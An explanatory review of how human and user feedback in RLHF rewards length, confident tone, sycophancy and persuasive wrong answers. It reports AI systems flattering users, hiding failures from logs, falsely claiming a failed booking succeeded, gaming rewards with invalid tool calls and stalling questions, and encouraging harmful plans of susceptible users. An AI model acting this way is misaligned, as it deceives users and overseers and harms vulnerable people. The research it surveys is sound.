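Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge on the true reliabilities if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences. But if raters belong to groups that consistently disagree, there may be no single true preference. Suppose the policy has learned the hundred raters' 73–27 split, and one of the 27 always sides with the minority on similar pairs. If the program fully updates this person's reliability after each round and the policy's predictions stay the same, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.77, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. Once it drops below 0.5, w is smaller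 than p, and training pushes the policy away from this person's choices. RE-PO would then treat a maintainer who sincerely prefers thorough rewrites the same as someone who keeps pressing the wrong button.

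## Which irrelevant or harmful qualities do raters reward?

Suppose another hundred raters judge the invoicing job from the two assistants' reports alone, and 90 of them choose B, the worse repair, because its report, unlike A's, admits no gaps. These raters agree with one another more than the earlier group, which split 73–27, so a developer who measured only agreement would wrongly think the new labels were better.

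Raters can only reward what they notice, and they notice an answer's length, layout and tone more easily than whether its claims are true or which files an assistant changed. Judging by these visible qualities is often sensible, because careful answers tend to be longer and better organised than careless ones. But in training, a policy can learn to produce these qualities without the care that usually accompanies them.

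### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement comes from longer answers. Paid raters had labelled only one of their three datasets, WebGPT, which contains 19,600 examples of long answers to general questions. The second took its preferences from upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies, so no person judged them.

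Raters in WebGPT preferred longer answers only slightly, choosing them 55.7% of the time. But when a reward model trained on those choices scored sets of eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning then raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. Improvements within bands accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

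The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training on the real reward model. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text than the formula did but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively.

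They conclude that reward models are the main source of the bias toward longer responses. Most comparisons in these datasets were hard to learn from, and the reward model scored the two responses almost equally. When it scored one response much higher, it usually favored the longer one, including in many comparisons where that was the wrong choice. Because length is much easier to learn than accuracy, a slight preference for longer responses in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model's scores.

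Raters may be right to prefer longer answers, since these may contain more of what the user needs. Length explained some but not most of the advantage of Stiennon's trained summarisers, and verbosity was barely correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

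Formatting raises the same difficulty. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w · d)

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, measured by their length and their use of headings, lists and bold text, and w is the weight voters appear to give it. The scores r_A and r_B then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Length had the largest effect of these features. The adjustment lowered the ranking of GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, and raised the rankings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

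Nobody assigned the formatting at random, though. If a model uses lists because it has more options to present, the adjustment also takes away credit for those options. A cleaner test would show voters the same content in two layouts.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues did vary tone deliberately. They gave chatbots a hidden instruction to write authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

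| Tone requested | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer mistakes. The researchers' sample also covered two other styles, so each of their percentages comes from only about 60 answers, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to roughly eight errors. The evidence that the crowdworkers missed errors is stronger, because they underestimated the error rate in every tone.

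The raters had little time to do better. Hosking and colleagues paid them 60 pence to check two answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a median time of less than three minutes per pair. In that time, a rater had to read both answers, look for seven kinds of error and give each answer an overall score.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested how much errors matter to people who aren't looking for them. One group marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, while another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less. Training on overall scores would therefore penalise a refusal more heavily than a factual error.

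Asking raters about factual errors separately only partly helps, because their overall impression of a response affects their other answers. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a prompt with a response to a different prompt. Raters marked these responses as containing more factual errors, even though being irrelevant to the prompt doesn't make a response's facts less accurate.

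Perceived assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Assertiveness may raise ratings, but the researchers note that people may also see good answers as more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, gave answers that sounded more assertive than answers of the same rated quality from Cohere's Command 52B. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in more than their use of human feedback.

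### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters reward it. They had GPT-4 label how the two replies differed in each of about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, on qualities including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each quality affected the rater's choice with the others held constant. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest predictors, though it raised a reply's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points.

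That result depends on GPT-4's labels and on comparisons that were not designed to test this. Some of the users were presumably right, so the correct response was to agree with them. To show that people like agreement even when it is unwarranted, researchers need cases where they know, or have good reason to think, that the user is wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Some of the test cases were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the poster in all of these cases, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of them on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing deception, self-harm, illegal acts and similar conduct. On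 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was higher by 48, apparently in percentage points.

The paper's summary figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, needs careful interpretation. It seems to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The human rate for the Reddit posts is also 0% by construction, because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts that the community had condemned, although individual members may well have sided with the poster. They report that their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline.

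For the other two datasets, the rates exclude responses that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's conduct, and most responses did neither. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If it endorsed 47% of those, it explicitly approved of about a tenth of all the statements.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to take their side or not to. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise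 or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Effect of the flattering reply, compared with the critical one | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Changing the reply's tone from neutral to warm had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that a person rather than an AI had written the reply also had no significant effect on either, although they trusted the reply less when told an AI had written it.

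Despite these effects, people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair. Training on such ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

It is less certain how far this applies to paid raters. Participants judged advice about their own behaviour, or behaviour they were told to imagine as their own. A contractor comparing two replies written to a stranger has less reason to enjoy the flattery. The evidence therefore bears most directly on feedback from ordinary users, which OpenAI later said may have contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update (covered in a later section). Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show how often they would have chosen flattery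 over criticism if shown both.

The experiments also had no neutral reply because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The percentages therefore measure the difference between flattery and criticism, and some of that difference may exist because criticism made people more contrite than they would have been with no advice. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and pressing them to apologise would not have been better advice.

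### Wrong answers that persuade

People may like a long or flattering answer and still recognise that it is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make false answers harder to recognise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In their first task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of close reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes.

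In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count wrong judgments, and they paid people more for correct ones.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once using a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and once using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Training hardly changed how often either version was correct, but people's approval of the answers rose by 6 percentage points for the first version and 9 for the second. Approval of the programs rose by 14 points.

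| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all judgments that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| The same, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| The same, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between the two options. Less effort doesn't explain the decline, since people on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of participants, depending on the setting, making more errors after the model was trained.

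Wen and colleagues also found that the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about academic publishing, and a participant cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read and lacked the obvious errors that people look for first. Some passed every test a participant wrote but failed most of the benchmark's tests.

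The programming result is weaker evidence about raters than it appears, because the training used no human judgments. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. They chose this rule after noticing that people usually check a program with a couple of simple tests, and it agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But the model was still learning to satisfy a weak automatic check. A developer who wrote only two easy tests for the invoicing software could get the same result without any human ratings.

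### Disputed evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found a more serious problem with the reading task. The training program cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and classified 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer confidently from the shortened version. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage, so they could not distinguish a true argument from a false one that sounded just as good.

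In these conditions, a model can learn to sound right even though it can hardly learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter, whatever the question. Wen and colleagues had released a version from before reinforcement learning, which already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they removed the passage from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original setup, it had fallen as the reward rose. So access to the passage explains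 most of the gain in accuracy, but the fall in accuracy as the reward rises seems to depend on other details too.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since someone with three minutes can't read the whole passage either, but a much weaker one of hiding the passage from the policy. A company that trains a model to answer questions about a document will normally let the model read it. The original paper also presented its setup as ordinary practice and did not mention the shortening.

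The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the original study with human participants, and they retrained only one of the three models. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs, but they didn't test whether fixing this would change the result. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original study shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

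The participants' error rates are still a sound measure of how people with little time respond to polished wrong answers. It also counts in the original study's favour that when Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Reinforcement learning was therefore not enough on its own to produce the effect, and wrong answers also had to be able to earn the reward. After the critique, though, the study can't be used to estimate how often normal RLHF produces polished wrong answers.

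### When hiding an error earns a better rating

Even a careful and unhurried rater can reward the wrong behaviour if some of the evidence is out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this happens. They assume that a rater sees only an observation of what an agent did, such as a log, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the log with the higher expected value under that belief. The chance of preferring log 1 to log 2 is:

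σ( β · [expected value given log 1 − expected value given log 2] )

In this formula, β measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. The rest is the Bradley–Terry model with the rater's estimates in place of true values. In the paper's example, an agent installing software can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them.

The invoicing assistant could face a similar choice when it has to resend 40 corrected invoices. Suppose success is worth 5 points to the maintainer. A failure that the assistant reports is worth 0, because she can send the invoices herself. A hidden failure is worth −2, because customers go on paying by the wrong date. The log shows no errors after either a success or a hidden failure.

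The maintainer thinks that a clean log means success 80% of the time. She values a success at 5 points and a hidden failure at −2, so a clean log is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2), or 3.6 points, to her. She values a log with an error message at 0. If β is 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the reported one with a probability of σ(3.6), about 97%. If she could see what had happened, she would prefer the honest report 88% of the time. Her reasoning is correct given what she can see, and additional raters who see only the same logs would vote the same way. She would be more likely to prefer the error message only if she believed that more than 71% of clean logs hid a failure.

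Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the rater overestimate its performance by more than she otherwise would. They also describe an opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent puts effort into making good work look good. When the assistant succeeds and leaves a clean log, the job is worth 5, but the maintainer rates it at only 3.6. Suppose it could prove its success with a long log that takes 1 point's worth of her time to read. The job would then be worth 4 and she would rate it at 4, so the assistant would earn a higher rating for doing something slightly worse.

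Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF treats as best isn't truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that the agent sees everything, and that comparisons are unlimited. The result describes what RLHF rewards, so it doesn't predict how quickly a real model would learn to hide errors. Raters might also become suspicious. According to Lang and colleagues, a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would value its work correctly on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

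One remedy is to model what the rater can see. If the developer knows that clean logs are ambiguous, and how the maintainer interprets them, the learning program can take that into account. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values and sometimes can't. In the invoicing example, a comparison of two identical clean logs reveals nothing about which one hides a failure. Showing the maintainer whether the invoices reached customers would help more. (A later section covers tools that help raters find such evidence.)

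### Are the raters to blame?

Evidence that people reward a quality does not establish that their ratings put it into a model. The model could have picked it up from the text it first learned from or from example answers it imitated. A later stage of training could also have added it. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Quality | A rival explanation | A result that would count against blaming raters |
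|---|---|---|
| Length | Reward models learn length too easily | Answers grow just as much after training on labels that don't favour length |
| Confident tone | The model imitates confident writing | Raters who have the facts in front of them produce an equally confident model |
| Agreement with the user | The model agreed as often before preference training | Preference training leaves its rate of agreement unchanged |
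| Persuasive wrong answers | The policy lacked the information to be right | People's error rates don't rise when the policy and the reward model have that information |
| Hidden failures | The agent learned to hide them to pass automatic checks | Raters who see complete logs produce an agent that hides just as many |

The length experiments come closest to a proper test of whether the preferences in the data cause the bias. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. With the Stack Exchange data, training then shortened the model's answers from 203 tokens to 148, and simulated judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. The preferences in that dataset clearly drove length. With RLCD, answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82, compared with 94 under standard training. RLCD's labels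 didn't come from people, so the bias doesn't require human raters. The researchers learned little from the test about WebGPT, the only dataset with paid raters, because the reward model trained on its balanced data was right just 52.6% of the time.

There is evidence that models can tend to agree with users even before training on human ratings. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's stated views, and that models did this before any RLHF. Cheng and colleagues tested finished products, so we can't tell from their endorsement rates which stage of training was responsible.

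A developer could test whether raters' taste for agreement causes flattery by training two copies of one starting model on the same replies. One copy would learn from raters' ordinary choices, and the other from choices made by people who knew whether each user was right. Raters' taste for agreement would be the cause if only the first copy flattered users, but not if both did so equally often. If the second copy flattered users less than the starting model had, better-informed raters could correct the habit even though raters had not created it.

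## Can reactions from ordinary users be used for training?

The company behind the coding assistant can learn something about what the maintainer thought of the invoicing repair without asking her to rate it. She might press a thumbs-down button, undo the edits, ask for the same thing again in different words, or stop using the product. Such reactions cost the company very little, arrive in large numbers and come from real work. She also knows what she wanted, while a contractor reading her request would have to guess. But she isn't trying to produce good training data, and she may never find out that Assistant B rewrote eleven unrelated files.

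### What people leave behind

Most people never press a rating button. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, studied the logs of a popular Chinese AI assistant. In 40,000 conversations they found only 65 clicks on "dislike" (0.16%), but 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat tool for programmers where users rated about 0.6% of turns, while the tone of their follow-up messages gave some evidence of their reactions in two thirds of conversations.

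Behaviour is plentiful but harder to interpret than a rating. Hong and colleagues point out that people share a reply because they like it or because they want to complain about it. They also treat skimming as a sign of dissatisfaction, and infer it from how soon the user writes again. By their rule, a user who responds to a 400-character reply within 30 seconds has skimmed it, but someone who found the answer in the first line would also respond that quickly. Code completion offers a clearer signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an editor plugin that records whether the programmer pressed Tab to accept a suggestion, and counts ten seconds without a Tab as a rejection.

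Reactions come from a small, non-random sample of users and moments. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies receive one. Hearts are concentrated in chats involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Developers will therefore learn little from hearts about how well the chatbot does more practical tasks, such as writing spreadsheet formulas.

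Users' written complaints can help models correct their answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the comment raised the share of revisions that dealt with the complaint from 70% to 89% for a large model, and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In cases where only the revision based on the comment succeeded, an AI judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the comment picked the successful one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The researchers suspect that relying on such judges led earlier studies to underrate user feedback.

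The results from real conversations call for some caution because another AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (κ = 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, so that the right correction was known, and comments helped there too. But the experiment only revised answers and did not train a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied users' comments as a source of training signals and found gains on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

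Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has explained what they want, but the next person to ask may not want a vegan recipe. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model classified only 47.9% of comments as ones that should influence answers to everyone who asked the same question.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

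OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs reward 0.3, the frank reply wins by 0.12. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.04, even though the scores are unchanged.

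Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. It launched the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

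The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the new reward had trained the model to earn. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. If people rate flattery highly, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a more flattering model will do well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In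 its fuller account, it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings rather than the other changes. The review's failure is better documented, since OpenAI had warnings from its testers but gave more weight to users' approval.

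### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the kind of comparison that is missing from the GPT-4o case. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive, and related to lasting satisfaction. To check the last point, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

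The team then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million training examples and deliberately raised the share with hearts to 10%. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though only 1 in 1,000 replies gets one and many of the others must be good. P[Love] predicted hearts fairly well (a ROC-AUC of 0.85), but it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

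Single reactions are nearly as good a format for training data as comparisons. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between replies than one trained on the full comparisons. But the labels came from people who had been asked which reply was more helpful, while a user's heart reaction can mean "thank you" or "goodnight".

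For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, but varied the weight on P[Love]. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
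|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The paper's introduction says that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The smaller gain of 9.7% is barely statistically significant. The true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and leave many hearts.

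Training mainly changed the chatbot's personality. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies did not get longer, because the team had made sure that P[Love] depended little on length. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The rise in "bye" came from users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight, though that version answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

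### Four biases in users' reactions

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion about the same kinds of signal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were. They also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including hearts, thumbs, written comments and whether the person continued the chat within ten minutes. They decided that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

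- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reward the final answer. The predictor therefore learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes. Flattery gets credit for help that came earlier.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can do well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
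- A user who was happy a few messages ago is likely to react well to the next reply too, so the predictor relies too much on earlier mood.

The last two biases can make a predictor look much better than it is. A score based on the activity or the user's mood is the same for every possible reply to a given message, so it can't help the policy choose between them. A predictor can therefore be accurate across millions of conversations and still be poor at ranking replies to the same message.

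The team's twelfth version, V12, became too good at earning its reward. Before each release, Nie and colleagues checked how often their reward models scored the new version's replies above the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long A/B test, the number of users barely changed (+0.05%), but active users used it 2.9% less on average. V12 also used far more emojis than most earlier versions.

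Nie and colleagues afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They don't state how much of V12's reward came from predicted user reactions, so the failure is a warning about learned scores in general (the next section explains why). But they give it as one reason for using the user-signal models only to help rank samples. For each user message, a model writes several replies and the reward models score them. If the best reply is good enough, the team adds it to the examples that the next version learns to imitate. The team used only two user signals for this, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation.

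Ranking is more similar to direct reward than it sounds. Han and colleagues also trained their chatbot by picking the best of four replies, and it still learned to say "bye". However, they repeated the selection over roughly 10,000 training steps and made hearts a separate objective. Nie and colleagues rebuilt their examples once per version and used the user signals only as extra scores, which gave the policy less opportunity to exploit them. Their later versions did well in A/B tests, and V14 raised the number of users by 8.8%. But each release changed many things at once, so these gains don't show that the ranking helped. The gains are also in usage, which may not match how much users benefited.

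### Training a coding assistant on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses people's reactions as a direct reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can convincingly simulate a programmer's computer but not the programmer, so Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what its users do. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the update if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained.

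In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. A surviving edit is better evidence than a heart reaction, because the programmer has had some chance to run the code. It is still weak evidence about Assistant B, because if the maintainer accepts all twelve changed files without reading them, the eleven unrelated rewrites will survive along with the repair.

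Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure from counting. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer's other shortcut was to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. If a risky edit has a 40% chance of earning 1 point and a 60% chance of losing 1, it scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question, which scores 0, is the better choice. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Thumbs-up ratings in Nie and colleagues' data had the opposite fault of giving clarifying questions too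 little credit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use than in a simulation because real users want their work done and will object, which makes each attempt a kind of bug report. This is persuasive for failures that users notice, but their objections won't expose a shortcut that pleases them. For example, if Composer learned to describe sprawling rewrites as small fixes, users might well send fewer dissatisfied messages.

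### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot that trains on its own users' ratings could also learn to treat some of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users because exposing real people to the results would have been unethical and expensive. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

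In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as though it had never tried, or to make the user doubt the trip was a good idea. In a therapy-like setting, users who wanted support for drug use or violence rewarded the chatbot when it encouraged them, and it learned to encourage them.

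The researchers then changed most of the therapy users so that they no longer rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions did not have to mention gullibility, since any cue that distinguished the two groups seemed to be enough.

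Behaviour aimed at 2% of users is easy to miss. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The behaviour would probably look like an improvement in an A/B test, because the people it harms give it good ratings. The trained chatbots also scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two safeguards gave disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch.

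Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so their experiments can't show how common such people are or how strongly they would influence a real product. The researchers also admit that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful actions they took, was unrealistic. The important finding is that training can teach a model to single out a small group whose ratings reward harm, if something in the conversation identifies them. Paid raters are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

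### Judging after the consequences

The booking chatbot earned good ratings because users rated it before they found out that they had no ticket. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the judgment later. The evaluator decides which conversation was better only after seeing what happened when the user acted on the advice, or a simulation of what would probably have happened.

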